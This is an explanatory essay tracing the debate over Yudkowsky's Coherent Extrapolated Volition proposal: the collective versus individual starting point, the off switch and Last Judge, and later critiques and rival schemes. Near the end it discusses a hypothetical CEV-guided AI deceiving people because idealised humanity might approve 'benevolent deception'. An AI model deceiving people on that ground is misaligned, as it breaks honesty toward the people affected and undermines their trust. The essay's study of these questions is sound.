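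When Rovner protested that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky said he had once been a libertarian who would have ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but he had come to think that ruling out such effects would also eliminate a great deal of human nature, not all of it bad. He said that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allowed coercion, and he was not sure it was incorrect. Rovner replied that he thought he understood, but that it still felt uncomfortable.

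Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would put a bill of rights into whatever replaced the initial dynamic, perhaps one that no later vote could repeal. He would not write it himself, because if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Rovner's answer about people having power over themselves deserved a fuller reply. A right to be left alone gives a minority no control over how the majority lives. The programmers would also still be intervening if they chose the collective procedure. Yudkowsky acknowledged elsewhere in the essay that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His case against Rovner therefore rests mainly on his claim that a collective start would be easier to undo.

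### Could humanity undo the choice?

Yudkowsky accepted that individual volition might make sense as a final arrangement. He opposed it as a starting point because humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but could not go back. He told Rovner that if the opposite were true, he would advocate an individual dynamic.

If a hundred people each have a separate domain that nobody else can alter, and ninety-nine of them come to prefer common rules, they can adopt the rules among themselves but cannot bind the last one. They also cannot change the boundaries between domains if the programmers fixed those permanently. If the hundred instead start with a collective procedure and come to prefer separate domains, they can use the procedure to set them up. This asymmetry matters most for the rules about how people's volitions interact, which the programmers of an individual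 system would have to get "absolutely right" the first time.

The option of switching to an individual procedure does much less for Rovner's minority. If eighty of the hundred prefer to rule the other twenty, the collective procedure never becomes an individual one, because the twenty can't make that change themselves. The eighty could even prevent it permanently by removing the twenty from the procedure, as Yudkowsky's own example allows. He had told Ames in his email of 12 June that the collective volition could choose to change its own dynamic, and it could use that power to exclude people as well as to free them.

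As a compromise, the programmers could also start with separate domains and let a very large majority merge them. Humanity could then undo the separation, so Yudkowsky's argument from the one-way hatch would be much weaker. But Rovner's right would no longer be inalienable, and the programmers would have to decide how large the majority must be.

Another difficulty with an individual procedure is that someone must first decide what an individual is. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, and that this plan exists only in its genes and its parents' minds. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into an enormously enhanced infant that never became recognisably human. People with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage might similarly lack the wishes that would lead an AI to rescue them, as most other people understand rescue.

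Letting the infants go their own way seemed to Yudkowsky like following philosophy off a cliff, but he could imagine a thirty-second-century civilisation that saw nothing wrong with it. A collective procedure would let people decide, perhaps by requiring every young mind to reach some adult state before it chose where to go next. Under an individual procedure, the question would be settled in advance, because nothing outside the infant would count unless the infant's own extrapolated wishes took it into account.

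This is his best argument for a collective start, and it does not depend on reversibility. Infants cannot protect their interests through their own wishes, so somebody else has to protect them. The same is true of chimpanzees, but he left them out of the first round and let the majority decide whether to extend citizenship to them in the next. That left the decision to humans, even though he had named keeping chimpanzees in cages as a practice that people might one day regard as a crime.

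### Acting on humanity's behalf

XR7 asked why Yudkowsky was pursuing CEV, and whether his moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wanted. Yudkowsky replied that if all people wanted only what the others wanted, nobody would want anything in particular. He said he had his own morality, which might or might not take CEV into account, and that implementing CEV was "just my attempt not to be a jerk."

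Yudkowsky valued other people getting what they want, but he would refuse to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, and he thought it proper for a CEV to refuse too. He labelled this as only one person's opinion. It fits awkwardly with his answer to Rovner, because refusing some coherent wishes would limit the majority. He had declined to build in such a limit, so it would have to come from humanity's own extrapolated wishes.

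Atkins objected that the whole plan bypassed humanity. She agreed that it would be wonderful to stop people from destroying themselves, but said an AI that did so would still be an "alien" gift, and asked why humanity should not recursively improve itself instead. Yudkowsky said the best solution he could imagine was to live under CEV for a while, as a breathing space in which to grow up. He told her to assign the moral responsibility for the AI's help to the Singularity Institute and its donors. They were human and intended the result, he argued, so on an abstract level humanity would be solving its own problems.

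That reply is weak, because a few people acting for everyone is different from everyone improving. He gave a better reason elsewhere in the essay, where he warned that careless projects were likely to destroy the world and that growing computing power was making this easier every year. If he was right, humanity might not have time to improve itself first. But a small group would then have to act before the rest of humanity could agree to it, so it matters how much power the group would keep.

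### What the programmers still decide

The programmers would choose where the process started. Yudkowsky accepted that this might affect where it ended ("okay. Whatever"), provided that people ended up in a Nice Place to Live. He argued that small things have large effects, and that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might also change the future. He attributed his own interest in volition to Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. But programmers, unlike a bird, can foresee some of the effects of their choices. Yudkowsky granted that those choices would matter for reasons other than this sensitivity to small events, and asked the programmers to do their best to be fair.

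Yudkowsky also considered letting the programmers inspect the predicted outcome before committing to it, or appointing a tolerant, broad-minded Last Judge who would look at it and answer only yes or no. He worried that this would give people in the past a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, some would have been horrified that slavery had ended. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He was sure that something in humanity's future would horrify people today, however good that future was.

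But a judge who expected to be shocked might approve something that really was terrible. Yudkowsky imagined the Last Judge looking at the infants' weeping parents, reading the philosophical justifications, and having to decide whether to shut down the AI. He had not decided whether there should be a Last Judge. He expected the theory of Friendly AI to settle that, guided by the rule that nobody should trust a system until they see that it works better than they do. This was the main protection he had offered Rovner against a cruel majority.

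He was firmer about what the programmers must not do. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. They could not adjust a running CEV to suit themselves, but until the final launch they could stop it, vote as a team on whether to stop it, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. If it was stopped, humanity would be no worse off than before.

After stopping, the programmers could try again from a different starting point. Yudkowsky suggested an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. With enough attempts, however, the programmers could use the off switch to choose the outcome, by rejecting futures until they saw one they liked. He called this gerrymandering. He proposed to allow them "at least three tries", but added that anyone who needed more than three was incompetent.

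He put the influence of three tries at 1.6 bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among three is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A choice among sixteen, which he warned against, would be worth four. (If the programmers can also reject all three, they have four possible results and up to two bits.)

The figure understates the programmers' influence. It includes their choice among three candidates but not their selection of those candidates, and a team that proposes a civilisation of exceptionally nice people has already ruled out a vast number of alternatives. It also stays the same whether the three futures are nearly identical or one of them is a catastrophe. Yudkowsky did not treat the limit as absolute. He thought it might be better to continue "despite cries of gerrymandering" than to give up and let humanity perish.

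## How was the proposal discussed after 2004?

Yudkowsky's Last Judge could only approve the predicted outcome or stop it. On 31 August 2005 Ben Goertzel, who was working on his own general AI, wrote on SL4 that this was too crude. He suspected that extrapolating humanity's volition might not produce a single outcome for a judge to look at.

### Several end points

Goertzel hypothesized that minds growing far beyond human intelligence may settle into a small number of stable end points, which he called attractors, and that the same person may reach different ones depending on his surroundings. He did not know whether either hypothesis was true, but nobody knew them to be false. If both hold, the extrapolation yields only probabilities, and Goertzel asked whether the AI should then pick the end point that most people reach, averaged over all plausible environments.

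An example with invented numbers shows why this made him uncomfortable. Suppose that people end up merging into one mind, dividing into independent societies, or living quietly with little technology, and that three environments are equally likely.

| Environment | Merging | Independent societies | Quiet life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Third | 20% | 30% | 50% |
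| Average | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Merging has the highest average only because of the first environment, and it comes last in the other two. If the AI judged the first environment implausible and left it out, merging's average would fall to 20% and the other two options would tie at 40%.

A Last Judge who saw this result could accept merging or call everything off. Goertzel imagined a bolder judge who divided the universe among the end points in proportion to their probabilities, in this case 40%, 30% and 30%. But people at every end point might dislike the division, or only people at the judge's own end point might like it, and that end point might have a weight of 3.2%. He concluded that an extrapolator would be well worth building, but that he would not accept its results as good just because a judge had approved them.

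Yudkowsky had proposed that CEV leave options open where the extrapolation diverged, rather than act on the most common end point. He later explained the word "coherent" in the same way, in a passage quoted on the CEV wiki page of LessWrong, a discussion site he started in 2009. He said the AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's volition, and where there are several attractors it should keep acceptable paths open and "not try to decide itself". In the example, it would prevent a plague, which people at all three end points would want, and leave the rest to them. But some choices are hard to leave open, such as the code of the successor that the initial dynamic was supposed to write. People heading for a merged mind might want very different code from people heading for a quiet life.

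Goertzel's alternative would involve living people in the process. A first machine extrapolates the volition of present-day humanity, and everyone studies the result. A second machine then extrapolates the volition of the people who have studied it, and so on. Once successive results substantially agree for a few rounds, humanity has an approximation it can more or less trust. If the first machine were perfect, the later ones would only repeat its result, but Goertzel expected it to rely on many approximations. He also sketched a version in which superhuman AIs joined the study.

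Agreement between rounds is weaker evidence than it looks. If the first machine announces that humanity's volition is to merge, some people will start to favour merging because of the announcement. The second machine might then find 60% in favour and the third 75%, and the series would settle on the first machine's mistake. Yudkowsky had a similar worry when he guessed that a CEV would do harm by displaying its reasoning. Goertzel offered his scheme mainly for amusement, and thought accurate extrapolators would be much harder to build than superhuman AI.

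### The "C part"

Michael Wilson teased the list about its individualism in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, a message of 15 November 2005. He was replying to Russell Wallace, who favoured "domain protection", a scheme of permanent rules to keep groups of people in separate, protected domains. Wallace had come to accept that an AI must interpret people's wishes with some intelligence, or it would grant fatal ones. But for him "the real stumbling block is the C part", and he would have minded it far less if people could opt out of the path everyone else was following.

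Wilson defended the collective part on practical grounds, arguing that every society must settle some matters without unanimous agreement. He asked members to consider what those matters were, how to reach agreement on them with the least harm, and how much of the work they could pass to minds better than their own. They should then plan for having got some of it wrong. He believed that Yudkowsky had arrived at CEV this way. He also argued that extrapolated humanity would add the opt-out without being told if it was a good idea.

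Wilson then undercut this last argument. He thought that in practice the result would depend on the procedure's initial conditions and structure far more than Yudkowsky might like. Wallace might then lose his opt-out because of a programming decision rather than humanity's opposition. Wilson would rather adjust the structure, to make some conclusions easier to reach, than write rules directly. That would be worse for Wallace, who could at least have read a rule in advance.

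Wilson also compared CEV with other ways of giving an AI its goals. Designers could lay down permanent rules, let the AI revise its first rules as CFAI did, or have it carry out one specific task and shut down. With CEV, they would specify only a few rules, such as trying not to create sentient beings during the extrapolation, and have the AI derive its goals from people before it began to affect the world. Wilson leaned towards this approach but suspected that Yudkowsky was obsessed with finding one perfect solution. He would rather humanity reached the future "with a few problems to deal with" than perished while somebody chased perfection.

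### Hibbard's second critique

Bill Hibbard published his critique of the new theory in December 2005. He considered the theory an improvement on the guidelines SIAI had drawn from CFAI because it no longer relied on undefined words, but he thought his other complaints from 2003 still applied.

Hibbard read Yudkowsky as recommending that people ignore politics, since well-meaning designers were as likely as evil ones to produce an unfriendly AI. The plan could then succeed, he thought, only if SIAI built the first true AI, and he could not imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the precedent of George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who, by Hibbard's account, was treated this way after trying to patent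 an encryption device in 1977.

In the essay, Yudkowsky acknowledged the race and imagined SIAI finding the money and people and solving the technical problems "all before anyone else throws something together". But he did not explain how SIAI would win or what it would do if a government intervened, so Hibbard's complaint is still valid.

Hibbard also expected the extrapolation not to converge, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures and a single volition might not fit them all. The 2004 text addresses this by having the AI leave open what it could not settle and fail safely if the uncertainty was too great. Hibbard's sharper question was how a safe failure would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. Yudkowsky had promised that humanity would be no worse off if the programmers halted a CEV before launch, but that is true only if no careless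 competitor is close to building a superintelligence.

Hibbard's best point, which went back to 2003, was that only a very capable AI could work out humanity's volition, so something else would have to motivate it while it was becoming capable. He argued that human brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement, and he took SIAI to be assuming that its AI could do without it. This was not quite fair, since Yudkowsky had listed "reinforcement criteria" among the choices that programmers would make. But Yudkowsky had not said what the criteria should be, though he expected the programmers to tinker with the initial dynamic for years. An AI might pick up a bad goal during those years and still have it when it began to extrapolate people's volition.

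Hibbard argued that prediction is part of intelligence in general, not a special feature of CEV, and that without this feature CEV resembled his own plan to reinforce an AI for long-term human happiness. This argument was less convincing, because what people would choose can differ from what would make them happy, as with the man who would refuse the contentment drug.

Finally, Hibbard objected that the theory assumed a "final" state of human history, and said he preferred continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. Yudkowsky wrote about "final dynamics" and a "final outcome", but he also doubted that people would use CEV forever and wanted its rules to change if people screamed. Under his plan, only the programmers' special role would end permanently at launch.

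### Did Yudkowsky abandon CEV?

People often say that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Wikipedia's article on CEV made this claim in March 2026 and added that he had warned against confusing CEV with a practical strategy for AI alignment.

This comes from two jokes in the essay. At the start, Yudkowsky predicted that the text would not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken two days, but that the text was still not "too far from the mark". Later he exclaimed that the essay was already obsolete, meaning that he had mixed up CEV as a first procedure with CEV as a Nice Place to Live, and so had to demote his rules about coherence and influence. This is a different confusion from the one in Wikipedia's article. The correction did not change the main proposal, though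 he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

Yudkowsky still supported the proposal in 2008. In a blog post that year, written during a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, he referred readers to "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" for his view that programmers must not impress their own values on a Friendly AI. Like the "initial dynamic" he described in 2004, the AI he wanted would combine what all of humanity might conclude on reflection and overwrite its own code with whatever had the most coherent support.

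In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010), Nick Tarleton restated the proposal for the academic field of machine ethics, which studies how to make machines behave well. He presented it as a way to choose goals for machines of at least human-level intelligence, and compared it with other ways of creating "artificial moral agents". He argued that programming in any one ethical theory would run into philosophical and ethical difficulties, so it was better to build a system that discovers what goals people would want it to have on reflection. He also described parts of the idea that were still underspecified.

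In 2004 Yudkowsky meant CEV for the first superintelligence. By the time of *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, he thought that a project might agree on CEV for its second AI, and that the first should carry out some limited task that got humanity out of immediate danger. He considered CEV too hard for a first attempt because the AI would have to act on its own without a fixed end to its mission, and because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on values. He had postponed CEV, so it is inaccurate to call it "obsolete". LessWrong's wiki page used to make the same claim about obsolescence, but the claim is gone from the version of 17 April 2026, edited by Oliver Habryka, who runs the site.

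### Averaging instead of extrapolating

In a 2010 blog post, *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel offered a rival proposal and retold the story of Fred and Steve with a marriage in place of a murder. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. He believes that sex appeal is never a proper reason to marry, and he hopes to become a celestial being who feels no lust. Without his unconscious motive, the match would disgust him. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that told him such a thing about himself and then acted on it.

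An actual CEV might rarely stop a wedding, since it was meant to act on wishes that many people share, and Yudkowsky hoped it would choose background rules instead of managing individual lives. But he had not included that hope in the initial dynamic. The parody also shows how much the original story depends on its ending, since readers easily accept the analysis of Fred's motives when it saves Steve's life.

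Goertzel went back to the ordinary meaning of volition, which is what a person actually chooses. In this sense, Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie. Under Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), the AI collects the goals and beliefs that people have now and looks for one combined set. The set should be logically consistent and compact, resemble people's own sets on average, and contain beliefs well supported by evidence. CAV combines goals with beliefs because a goal often makes sense only given certain beliefs.

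This is more definite than CEV, but Goertzel admitted that it left many settings to choose, including the kind of average. Suppose there are three people and two candidate sets. The first set is at a distance of 1 from two of the people and 10 from the third, and the second is at a distance of 5 from everyone. The first has the lower average distance, 4 against 5, but the second has the lower average squared distance, 25 against 34. The choice of average therefore determines whether the AI may neglect one person to please two, and Rovner and Yudkowsky had disputed a similar question in 2004. Goertzel suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone described it as precisely.

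He also had some loosely related experimental evidence. When he started a reasoning program with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them step by step, the result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. He feared that extrapolation might similarly take people far from anything they now believe. He also thought that outgrowing illusions for themselves is part of what makes people human, and that an AI that did this for Fred would take something from him.

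CAV takes people more or less as they are, so Goertzel expected it to inherit more of humanity's bad side. He suggested counting only the goals that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude the wishes of people in a rage but not a hatred that someone holds calmly.

### Whose volitions?

Members of LessWrong also reopened the question of whom to include. In October 2011, one proposed starting with a small, distinguished group, such as the winners of the Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. The writer argued that scanning a few brains would be far easier than scanning seven billion, that similar people would have fewer conflicting wishes, and that eminent scientists were more likely than average to turn out nice. The writer considered the unfairness trivial compared with what was at stake, and added that the group might later include everyone. The post received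 114 comments, according to the site's list of posts on CEV.

Some commenters replied that laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which CEV already adds, and that a small group of similar people with large egos might go wrong together. Another suggested drawing the group by lot. That would save nearly as much labour without anyone having to choose an elite, so the practical argument doesn't support using Nobel laureates in particular.

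Yudkowsky still favoured including everyone alive, but on Arbital he made a large concession to Rovner's fear of a selfish majority. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition. It would then extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and let them approve or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's volition that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky saw poetic justice in the second round, because people who would happily exclude others would have little reason to complain about being excluded themselves.

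In 2004 Yudkowsky had refused to give programmers a larger vote than anyone else. His later proposal would give them and the other contributors a veto, exercised by their extrapolated selves. This would protect a minority that helped to build the AI, but other minorities would be protected only if the contributors cared about them.

Yudkowsky had also hoped that bargaining would protect minorities. In a model he took from Nick Bostrom, people can concentrate their limited influence on what matters most to them, so a few who care strongly about animals could outweigh many who hardly care. In 2023 he added a note accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 99% of people want the same good future, worth +1 to them, and that 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone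 else. For the majority, failed bargaining is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. An empty future, worth 0, is slightly better, so the majority would concede everything else to the 1% to avoid the hell.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from that version, and that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not fit to implement CEV. He also raised a much more serious doubt than the jokes of 2004 had, saying that "CEV probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try", meaning people without enhanced intelligence.

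### CEV in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong members were still proposing replacements for CEV in December 2025, when Roger Dearnaley suggested grounding an AI's learning of values in evolutionary psychology. According to LessWrong's wiki page, people also often use the name more loosely, for what an idealised version of a single person would want. The page lists two main problems with the proposal, that it is hard to implement and that human values may not converge. To support the first, it quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". In the essay, he was describing an attempt to write an ordinary computer program for it, whereas his plan was to teach a generally intelligent AI.

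The looser meaning allowed a new version of the old argument about terrorists. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026) argued that most people, including dictators, would want a world of flourishing people if they had all the knowledge and time they needed and no longer had to defend their power. He attributed much of rulers' apparent evil to the demands of staying in office. Commenters answered that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and one thought Putin controlling a superintelligence would be worse than extinction. Both sides relied on their impressions of human nature. Habryka still wanted broad representation, but thought the wrong person's values were much less dangerous than a future with no human values.

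Researchers now tend to treat CEV as a precursor. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as an early form of "indirect normativity", Bostrom's term for having an AI work out the right standard instead of having people write it down. The paper aims to support human flourishing throughout the development and use of AI by many actors with different goals. It does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent end point, an idea Goertzel and Hibbard both doubted in 2005. Yudkowsky had not quite assumed this either. The larger difference is that he was planning for a single superintelligence that would shape the future.

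*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, shares Yudkowsky's preference for idealised wishes over actual ones, but objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If a CEV-guided AI concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, it would deceive people. The paper therefore requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no volition can override, because almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. This argument works well for accuracy and competence, which CEV already presupposes in "knew more" and "thought faster". It works less well for honesty, because a deceiver can succeed at many things, and *Position* concedes that idealised people might not insist on honesty. A ban on deception is closer to the inalienable rights that Rovner wanted and Yudkowsky declined to include.
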